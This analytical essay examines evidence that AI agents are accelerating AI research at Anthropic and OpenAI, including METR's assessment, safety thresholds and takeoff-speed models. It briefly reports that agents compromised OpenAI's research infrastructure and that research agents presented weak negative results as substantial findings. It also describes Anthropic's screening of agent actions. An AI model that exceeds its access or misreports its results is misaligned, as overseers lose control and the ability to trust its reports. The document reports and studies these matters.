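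Claude achieved a 52-fold speed-up in Anthropic's fixed optimisation test. Anthropic compared this with what a skilled researcher achieves in one working day, and a person with a month might get much further. The starting code also had plenty of inefficiency left to remove. In the NanoGPT speedrun, where contestants had already removed most of the inefficiency, the best agents in METR's test gained only about 1.5%. Agents are clearly much faster than people at finding the first large savings, but we can't tell from these tests how they would do on a laboratory's real training code, which good engineers have been optimising for years.

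Anthropic gave its agents more freedom in a project on weak-to-strong supervision. The problem was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The project measured success as

$$\text{share of gap recovered} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

where the floor is how well the weak supervisor does on its own, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, recovering 23% of the gap would mean a score of 64.6%, and recovering 97% would mean 79.4%.

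Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% over 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute. They came up with hypotheses, tested them in experiments all of their own design, and shared their findings with one another. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

The agents had about ten times as many working hours as the people, but the costs were closer. At the $150 an hour that METR used for the speedrun, two people working 40 hours each would cost $12,000, not counting compute for their experiments. On these rough figures, the agents were much better value.

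The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, though. The agents were trying to raise a score on a small set-up, while Anthropic wanted a method for supervising large models. It is hard to know how much of the 97% was progress on supervision rather than a good fit to one test.

Agents now do some of this work on real models too. According to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI announced in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. The paper also notes that OpenAI's 81-page system card, the document that sets out a model's abilities and risks, doesn't mention this contribution. That makes it difficult to tell what Sol did and what people did.

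OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. Its researchers had more compute as well as better agents, so the record can't all be due to AI. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes in the previous six months still involved at least one human intervention. A researcher who corrects an agent twice may have saved most of a day, but the need to intervene limits how many agents one person can direct.

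Handing experiments to agents has also caused problems. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service that its training depended on, then restored it with more restrictions. The compute going to reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time. It screens every action before an agent carries it out. Of more than a billion screening decisions that month, about one in 47,000 blocked an action, or more than 20,000 in total.

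### Choosing what to try

Anthropic thinks people still have better taste and judgement about which problems to work on, which findings to believe and when to give up on an idea. To see whether Claude was improving, Anthropic found 129 moments in real Claude Code sessions from early 2026 when a researcher chose a direction that sent the session off course for a while. It gave several Claude models the session up to that point and asked each to propose a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's idea or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

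A score of 51% does not mean the model matches researchers, because the sample included only moments when the researcher chose badly. Anthropic acknowledges this and ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, where the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Suppose every decision were of one kind or the other, and the judge preferred a model's suggestions 64% of the time when the researcher chose badly and 20% of the time when the researcher chose well. The model would be preferred in half of all decisions only if the researcher chose badly about 68% of the time ($0.64 \times 0.68 + 0.20 \times 0.32 \approx 0.50$). Researchers at a leading laboratory surely choose badly less often than that.

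The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either number alone. With 129 moments, the rise is about twice its standard error if we treat the two results as independent, so it is probably real. But the judge only compared proposals, and nobody ran the rejected steps to see the results. A model like this could still give a stuck researcher a useful second opinion, provided the researcher can tell when to use its suggestions.

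In the experiment that Salvaggio cites, Kirgis and colleagues tested an AI agent on almost the whole research process. They gave the agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing for experiments, and web access. The original authors then reviewed the agent's two papers and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

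Both agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas were much like the original authors'. They then tested these ideas on small datasets they had picked by hand or made up, and presented the weak negative results as substantial findings. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that. They finished hours early, with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

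The agents also had to send their drafts to AI reviewers. The reviewers raised many of the problems that human reviewers later found, and in dozens of rounds they never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. So AI could recognise that the research was poor, but the agents could not use that criticism to make a better plan.

Two papers is a tiny sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and nearly all the same failures appeared. Blind peer review would remove the reviewers' bias, and AI-written papers have passed it. However, a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. Peer review is also unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same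 papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round.

Later models may do better, but they still fall short on ordinary professional work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a November 2026 test of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its staff's jobs, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

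Anthropic argues that this missing judgement may not matter much. Ideas on the scale of the transformer arrive years apart, and in between, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks and fix it, work that Claude already does well. Even if Claude never develops good judgement, Anthropic thinks a conservative reading of its evidence implies compounding acceleration, because each person can steer far more work.

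The first half of this argument is plausible, but it conflicts with the estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that 88% of the efficiency gains up to 2023 came from two changes, one of them the transformer. If rare ideas matter that much, automating the work between them would produce less progress than Anthropic expects. The second half doesn't follow. Research gets faster when each person can steer more work, but progress compounds only if faster research keeps increasing how much a person can steer, or reduces how much steering the work needs.

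### What the companies claim about the whole process

In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing estimates of AI's role across all its research and development. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from 1% in March, and that AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of it. The categories come from an Epoch AI scale, on which leading the work ranks below doing it autonomously. Anthropic said Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work the company measured.

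The rise from 1% to 26% in about half a year may be less explosive than it looks, because a scale with a few broad categories can exaggerate a change. If Claude's contribution to a typical task went from 45% to 55%, a scale that recorded only who contributed more would move the whole task from the human column to the AI column. Such a scale can also hide a change, if Claude contributes steadily more to a task that never changes category. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives some outside support for taking the trend seriously, since METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

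OpenAI sorted the output of its researchers' coding agents using another Epoch AI classification, which divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Output grew in every category between January and August 2026. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January, and monitoring runs and giving technical help have since grown notably. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the output.

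OpenAI measured these shares in tokens, which understates planning, because a decision to drop a project can take one sentence while the code for one experiment may run to thousands of lines. Even so, the low figure for planning fits OpenAI's description of its work, in which people set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. The UK AI Security Institute's November 2026 primer describes much the same division of labour.

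The share of OpenAI's research compute going to internal coding agents has also risen 100-fold, which could mean a rise from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%. Only the second would bring OpenAI near the minimum for a self-sustaining loop under Cunningham and colleagues' budget method.

Other figures show how much individual researchers rely on agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, and the top tenth were each using more than $7,000. Before June, agents ran for less total time than researchers worked. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked. These figures measure the resources used for research and don't measure how many discoveries it produces. If four agents each spend an hour on the same bug and the researcher uses only one of the fixes, all four hours count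 as agent work.

OpenAI's clearest claim about its AI's ability is that it has built an automated research intern. In 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company expected AI to do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. OpenAI met the first goal on time by its own measurements, using a definition that covers only well-defined tasks. The frequent human interventions are consistent with this claim, since human interns also need help.

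The March 2028 goal is a system that can advance deep learning and alignment (getting AI to act as people intend) under human supervision. That is a much larger step than going from tasks of a few days to tasks of a few weeks. Unlike an intern, who is given a well-defined problem, a researcher often has to work out what the problem is. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were weakest at this. Meeting the goal would still not be full automation, because people would supervise the work.

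### Whether AI has redesigned the process

In almost all of these cases, AI works within a development process that people designed. AlphaEvolve improved a program used in training Gemini and found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered about 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. Extra capacity allows more experiments, but it doesn't change how anyone chooses them or judges the results.

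The agents in the weak-to-strong project came closer to redesigning AI development, because they chose which hypotheses to test and adjusted the search as they went. But people had set up the scoring, and the project produced a method for supervising models. A redesign would have had to produce a better way to run the next research project.

Laboratories have reorganised their work around AI, but people have decided how the work should change. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to the codebase before they can merge. When the company applied this reviewer to past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. At OpenAI, agents became good at fixing broken experiments, so fewer researchers came to the sessions where other teams helped them do this, and one team stopped holding the sessions.

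Anthropic suggests that finding and fixing bottlenecks may become an organisation's most important skill. An AI system with that skill might notice that experiments were waiting for review, work out which ones could safely skip it, and test whether skipping review led to better models. The system would then be redesigning the development process, but neither company describes an AI system doing this on its own.

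The clearest case is still AIDE², from Weco AI, a much smaller company. Its outer agent changed how a research agent chooses what to work on and what it remembers, and the new version did better on tasks that weren't used to select it. But Weco AI's engineers designed the outer loop, and a program could score every task.

A frontier laboratory may have gone further in private. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Globaia's summary, METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers at Anthropic describe "signs of life".

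## Whether AI progress has sped up, and how much AI explains

The best public evidence on whether this AI work makes models improve faster is METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR's staff were at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Readers can't fully verify that conclusion because of Anthropic's redactions.

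### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data included scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. However, Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

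*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR relies on donations and takes no fees from the companies it evaluates, though they give it free use of their models. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to a member of the team, who declined, and that METR could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

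The main published measure is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a series of forum posts that includes redrawn versions of METR's graph, puts the recent pace at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier pace of about 15.

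The result depends on how METR analyses the scores. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, making the recent change look too large, which would favour a figure nearer 1.4. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make its own series the better guide and favour a figure nearer 1.9.

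All these figures concern well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how far they apply to messier work. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated. The best models already answer most of the questions correctly, which leaves little room for higher scores and would tend to hide an acceleration.

### What besides AI could explain it

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress now runs at 1.9 times its old rate, AI would account for about 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the rate would be about 1.18 times the old one. Progress would then be about 1.6 times as fast with AI as without it.

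Outsiders can't check how METR arrived at the 80%. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI is now the main cause. Cotra works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment or see the full version. The redactions also cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Even the full evidence would not have settled the matter, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

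METR is confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training compute is not the explanation. It also looked at headcount data, since hiring is another possible cause. But laboratories' staff had been growing two- to threefold a year for some time, so hiring could explain an acceleration only if staff growth had itself sped up, and Cotra assumes it hadn't.

New training methods are a more serious rival explanation. Reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering, arrived in 2024. In November 2026, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* pointed out that the top score on the ordinary ECI began rising about twice as fast around that time because of OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled.

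Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 acceleration, because they were not yet good enough to have caused it. If reasoning training had doubled the pace of the frontier and AI assistance had then doubled it again, the top score should now be rising four times as fast as it originally did, but each company has sped up only once. Nostalgebraist therefore asks why Anthropic's acceleration isn't simply the effect of large-scale reasoning training, arriving about a year later than at OpenAI.

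METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. But it claims that AI explains most of why progress is still fast. Benchmark scores alone can't confirm this, because OpenAI's faster pace also continued after 2024, at first with little help from agents. Estimates of how much each new method contributed would be much better evidence, but Anthropic redacted the estimates of algorithmic progress.

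The remaining rival is experimental compute, which METR's finding about training compute does not rule out. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a laboratory has a strong incentive to give them more computing power to test their ideas. He uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

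Here $L$ is research labour, whether human or AI, and $C$ is the compute used for research and development. If both triple, the rate of progress triples, but tripling labour alone would raise it only about 1.8 times. On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55% of the gain. If other causes explain a fifth of the acceleration, as METR's guess implies, labour's share of the total falls to about 44%. Tadepalli likewise puts AI's share below 50%, and says this doesn't depend on the exact equation.

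Whether AI should get credit for the extra compute depends on the question. If Anthropic ran more experiments because AI made them worth running, AI was the underlying cause. But for the question of whether the acceleration can sustain itself, Tadepalli's way of counting is the right one, because a self-sustaining acceleration can't depend on a growing supply of chips. METR's 80% probably overstates what AI could do with a fixed supply.

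### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Cotra considers the assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She argues for two reasons that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more.

Progress comes from more training compute and better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four and training compute still contributes one, better methods must contribute three. Cotra allows that methods may be improving two to three times as fast as before.

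Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of experiments hasn't grown faster than usual, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times as much labour, because $\sqrt{9} = 3$. Her range of two to three therefore becomes four to nine. She then raises it to about ten, because faster progress uses up easy discoveries sooner. She finds it striking that Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold uplift.

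The estimate depends heavily on the assumption about experiments. If Anthropic's experimental compute also rose to three times its usual trend, three times as much labour would be enough to triple the rate of discovery. The required uplift would be even smaller if AI caused only part of the acceleration. The estimate's agreement with the staff's own figure is therefore weak evidence, especially since the developers in METR's 2025 trial overestimated how much AI was helping them.

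### Anthropic's warning threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress. According to Cotra's summary of the version that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and can plausibly attribute the doubling to AI. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had criticised the company for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it fully.

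In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report put Anthropic closer to the threshold, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall figure could plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

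In a separate review of the August report, published alongside its assessment, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they could plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Anthropic has since written in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though Cotra thinks it already has.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 means little because METR's confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. The choice of comparison matters more. Anthropic publicly compared its research speed with what it would be without AI, and on METR's figures that ratio is about 1.6. The threshold, as Cotra describes it, compares overall progress with its historical rate, which gives about 1.9. Anthropic could therefore be right that AI hasn't doubled its speed and still be at the threshold in its own policy.

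### What outsiders can measure

Evidence from outside Anthropic also shows an acceleration, but much of that acceleration began before AI agents could have helped much. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* examined four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, a combined index of mathematics tests, and an index from WeirdML, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools.

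Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of four measures, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. It fitted each curve to the earlier data, tested the curve's predictions for the next six months, and repeated this as it added more data. On three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as steeply. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

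This supports nostalgebraist's point that a new training method can speed up progress without much help from AI researchers. It also suggests that the acceleration could be narrow, since the three measures that sped up consist mainly of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Epoch AI found that several curves with a steadily rising rate also predicted well, so it couldn't tell exactly how progress was growing.

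More recent scores are above the earlier trend. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 set an ECI record of 174 in November, higher than the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra predicted. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169. A week later, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the new record. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point gain would normally take about four months. Two companies beating the trend is better evidence of faster progress than one, but a one-time jump with no change in pace would also put their models above the trend.

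METR's time horizon, its measure of task length, has also grown faster. METR originally estimated that it doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. After METR updated its test in early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets.

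It has become hard to tell whether that slowdown has begun. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) concludes from METR's tests of public models that the abilities useful for AI research are still improving quickly but getting harder to measure. For example, to compare a model with people on week-long tasks, researchers have to find people willing to spend that long on them.

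Benchmarks measure what models can do in a test. Discoveries are closer to what matters for research, and Cunningham and Rush (2026), in *How much has discovery accelerated?*, looked for changes in the rate at which people and AI together make them. Their note, which METR published in August 2026, covers three fields:

- The discovery of security vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply.
- Mathematical results had accelerated somewhat, although these are harder to count objectively.
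- The discovery of optimisations, such as faster algorithms, had not accelerated dramatically.

The result for optimisations is the most relevant to AI development, and it is some evidence against a strong feedback loop. But the note covers only public discoveries, and a laboratory that finds a cheaper way to train its models has good reason to keep it secret. The study also predates the autumn of 2026. The rise in security discoveries is real, but part of it may come from AI working through a large backlog of old flaws, and that part would not last.

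Revenue can also give a misleading impression of acceleration. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing at a roughly steady rate of three- to fourfold a year, and Anthropic's at about tenfold. Combined growth sped up because Anthropic's share of the total was rising.

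Suppose one company has revenue of 100 that triples every year, and another has revenue of 5 that grows tenfold every year. Their combined revenue grows 3.3-fold in the first year, 4-fold in the second and 5.5-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. The top ECI score can likewise start rising faster when a company that was improving faster all along takes the lead.

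### A jump, a faster pace or a rising one

The alarmed readings of METR's assessment depend on the pace of progress continuing to rise. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and Cotra writes that such an extrapolation would put superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details, and an absence of bottlenecks doesn't show that the pace is already rising.

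The table shows the total AECI points gained in three hypothetical scenarios. In each, a laboratory that had been gaining 15 points a year gains 29 in the first year. In the first scenario, the pace stays at 15 points a year, apart from a jump of 14 points in the seventh month. In the second, the pace rises immediately to 29 points a year and stays there. In the third, it climbs evenly from 15 to 43 points a year over the first year and keeps climbing.

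| Months since the start | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off jump | 4 | 8 | 25 | 29 | 37 | 44 |
| Steady faster pace | 7 | 15 | 22 | 29 | 44 | 58 |
| Pace that keeps rising | 5 | 11 | 19 | 29 | 54 | 86 |

A large jump would be fairly easy to see if a company tested enough models on either side of it. The natural candidate for such a jump is Claude Mythos, a family of larger models than Opus, Anthropic's previous best. Mowshowitz accepts that a jump at Mythos, with no other change in pace, could explain the public models' scores. He argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out, because their scores kept climbing faster than the old trend.

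After leaving out Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models, dprkay found that the data also fit a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. If that is what happened, the lasting acceleration is smaller than METR's figure of 1.9 suggests, and part of the year's gain came from moving to larger models, which Anthropic can't do every year.

A pace that is faster but steady is much harder to tell apart from one that keeps rising. In the table, the two series are never more than 3.5 points apart in the first year, and a straight line through the rising series would stay within about 2.3 points of it. Real scores are not precise enough to reveal differences that small. METR's graph includes two pairs of models, each made up of a public and an unreleased model with the same date, and the scores within each pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points. dprkay takes each pair to be versions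 of a single model.

The data rule out the most extreme possibilities. If the pace had started at 15 points a year and doubled every three months, Anthropic would have gained about 80 points in the year instead of 29. No acceleration also looks unlikely, since the lower end of METR's main interval is 1.5, although its least favourable analysis gives a result close to none.

Mowshowitz notes that the estimated speed-up rose from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic report to 1.9 once METR included newer internal models. The increase could reflect a rising pace or ordinary noise, since both figures are well inside METR's interval. He also notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. The gap between that forecast and the estimates is a good reason to distrust forecasts of slow change, but it doesn't show that the change is still getting faster.

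Waiting would help more than better statistics. The steady and rising series in the table are about 10 points apart after 18 months, in April 2027, and 28 points apart by October 2027. Scores could then show which series is more accurate, if the benchmarks still contain questions the best models get wrong.

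## What the loop implies for the speed and shape of takeoff

The speed of takeoff is how abruptly AI would move past people, its size is how far AI would get, and its breadth is what AI would be good at. Later scores won't show any of these, even if they show that the pace is rising. The strength of the feedback loop mostly affects speed. Size also depends on how much room is left for improvement, and breadth depends on which abilities the loop improves.

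### When to start and stop the clock

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano measured the speed of takeoff by the growth of the world economy, which now doubles roughly every two decades. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Takeoff would be slow if successive doublings took 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 years, and fast if the economy went straight from 20-year doublings to a one-year doubling. "Slow" is relative, since an economy that doubles in four years grows by 19% a year. In a slow takeoff, people would live through several years of plainly abnormal growth before the most extreme changes.

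Tom Davidson's 2023 report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measures takeoff by what AI could do rather than by what the economy produces. It uses the time between when AI could automate 20% of human cognitive work and when it could automate practically all of it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that these shares are weighted by economic value in 2020, so a task counts for more if people were paid more in total to do it. Davidson gave about a 50% chance that takeoff by this measure would last less than three years, and about a 25% chance that it would last less than one.

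The two measures can give different results. If AI went from 20% to 100% in 18 months, but companies and regulators took ten years to put it to use, takeoff would be fast by Davidson's measure and slow by Christiano's. Davidson's is the better guide to what a laboratory could do with its own models, and Christiano's to what everyone else would notice. Neither measures how far AI would advance after it matched people.

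### Years of progress in months

We can measure both the size and speed of takeoff by how many years of progress, at the recent pace, would happen in a shorter period. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) ask how much progress better software alone would bring once AI can do all AI research. A year of recent progress is about a tenfold rise in effective compute, which combines training compute and algorithmic efficiency, so three years' worth is a thousandfold rise.

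Three inputs do most of the work in their model:

- **Initial speed-up.** Full automation makes software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast.
- **Returns to research.** The value of $r$ starts between 0.4 and 3.6 and falls as the software approaches its limits.
- **Distance to those limits.** Software can improve by another 6 to 16 factors of ten, which is 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace.

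Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges. They estimated about a 60% chance of more than three years' progress in less than a year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years' progress in that time.

A simplified version shows how the first two inputs interact. Suppose software efficiency used to double every six months, $\lambda$ (the exponent that allows for duplicated work) is 0.5, and there is no limit on improvement. The table gives the number of months a thousandfold rise, or about ten doublings, would take.

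| Initial speed-up | $r = 0.7$ | $r = 1$ | $r = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 64 | 30 | 16 |
| 8 times | 16 | 7.5 | 3.9 |
| 32 times | 4 | 1.9 | 1 |

For the first few years' worth of progress, the initial speed-up can matter more than whether $r$ is above 1. A fading loop that starts with a 32-fold speed-up makes that progress sooner than a strong loop that starts with a twofold speed-up.

The value of $r$ matters much more for ten years' worth of progress, which takes about 33 doublings. With an eightfold start, that progress takes under five months if $r$ is 2, about 25 months if it is 1, and 52 years if it is 0.7.

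The initial speed-up is hard to estimate because it depends on how much faster research goes when many workers are added at once. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how many workers AI could add. OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and in one benchmark, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks that allowed up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow for the true number being ten times lower or higher. The calculation assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more compute to run than today's models.

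If a laboratory went from 2,000 researchers to 20 million, its research would go 100 times as fast with a $\lambda$ of 0.5, but only about 6 times as fast with a $\lambda$ of 0.2. Waiting for experiments would reduce both figures. A range of 2 to 32 is reasonable only because so little is known.

Chan and colleagues also calculate how quickly progress would accelerate without an initial jump. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months and use $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, the averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last, and the pace rises tenfold in about 17 months. They acknowledge that the calculation leaves out shortages of compute and data.

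I think this figure is too fast even if we accept the model behind it. A $\lambda$ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, as if they never got in each other's way. Ord presents the same equation with $\lambda$ no higher than 1. If we keep the ratio $r$ but set $\lambda$ to 0.5, each doubling takes 91% as long as the last, and the tenfold rise takes about 44 months instead of 17.

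Some of the times in the table are also shorter than a frontier training run, which can take three months or more. To improve its models that quickly, a laboratory would have to keep improving a model it had already trained, or train new ones in less time. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach could go.

### How far it could go

The limits on software are the most speculative input, and in Davidson and Houlden's model they matter most for the extreme outcomes. If the limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 6 to 16 years of progress away, 40% of the model's runs can never reach ten years of progress, however fast they go.

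The researchers set this range by asking various people how far AI could surpass the human brain in efficiency, then having others review the answers. In a comment under the paper, one of the researchers agreed that the true uncertainty is "way bigger" than the range, and that a wider one would give more weight to very dramatic explosions. A wider range should also extend downwards, because the loop could stall early.

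Ord lists several limits that could stop an intelligence explosion. The best possible neural network might be far less efficient than some other kind of program, and the best silicon chip might perform far below what physics allows. Training data may leave out a lot of what people know but never write down. An intelligence explosion could run into any of these limits long before it reached the limits of intelligence itself, so even a very fast takeoff could produce a fairly small gain in intelligence.

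Ord thinks a likely course for AI progress has four phases. Progress first grows at the pace people can manage. The growth rate then climbs as AI shortens each research cycle, until the cycles can't get much shorter. After that, progress continues at a high but steady rate and eventually levels off. On this account, the period of rising growth rates is a transition from a slower growth rate to a faster one, so a curve fitted to the middle of it would badly overpredict later progress.

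### What happens before full automation

Davidson and Houlden's clock starts when AI can do all the research. By then, much of the acceleration may already have happened.

Suppose full automation would eventually make progress eight times as fast. In one laboratory, AI is little help until it can do everything, and then the pace rises eightfold overnight. In another, AI gradually takes over more of the work, and the pace doubles each year for three years. Over those years, the second laboratory makes about ten years' worth of progress at the original pace. When AI takes over the last task there, the pace hardly changes, because it has already risen almost eightfold.

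Early help from AI also brings full automation forward. If full automation would take ten years without AI's help, the second laboratory gets there in three years, while the first takes all ten. Takeoff therefore comes sooner but is less abrupt when AI is useful early. If AI is useful only at the end, people have more time to prepare but less warning of when takeoff will come.

Anthropic's recent history looks more like the second laboratory. If its progress is already 1.9 times as fast as before, as METR estimates, reaching eight times the earlier pace would take only about another fourfold increase. The last tasks to be automated could still hold back a lot of progress. But in Tadepalli's model, acceleration can sustain itself before AI takes over those tasks, so there may be no clear moment when self-sustaining acceleration begins.

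### Slower loops through chips and money

A software loop uses the chips a laboratory already has. AI could also design better chips, build more of them, or earn the money to buy them. These loops differ mainly in how long each gain takes to lead to more research.

Better software can go back into research almost at once or after a training run, but a better chip design must first be manufactured. A new factory takes years to build, and Ord gives a timescale of decades for a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on chips. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* puts the loops outside software at five to 20 years, compared with a few months for software.

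The slower loops may be more likely to keep progress accelerating without help from the others. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a rough research note, estimates that chance for each loop. The delays in the table are approximate.

| Loop | Delay before the gain returns | Chance that it sustains acceleration alone |
|---|---|---|
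| Software | Days to months | About 50% |
| Chip technology | A year or more | About 65% |
| Chip production | Several years | About 80% |

Finding a second improvement to an algorithm tends to be harder than finding the first, but a second chip factory is not much harder to build than the first, at least until land, energy or materials run short. So the software loop, which could accelerate fastest, is also the most likely to stall.

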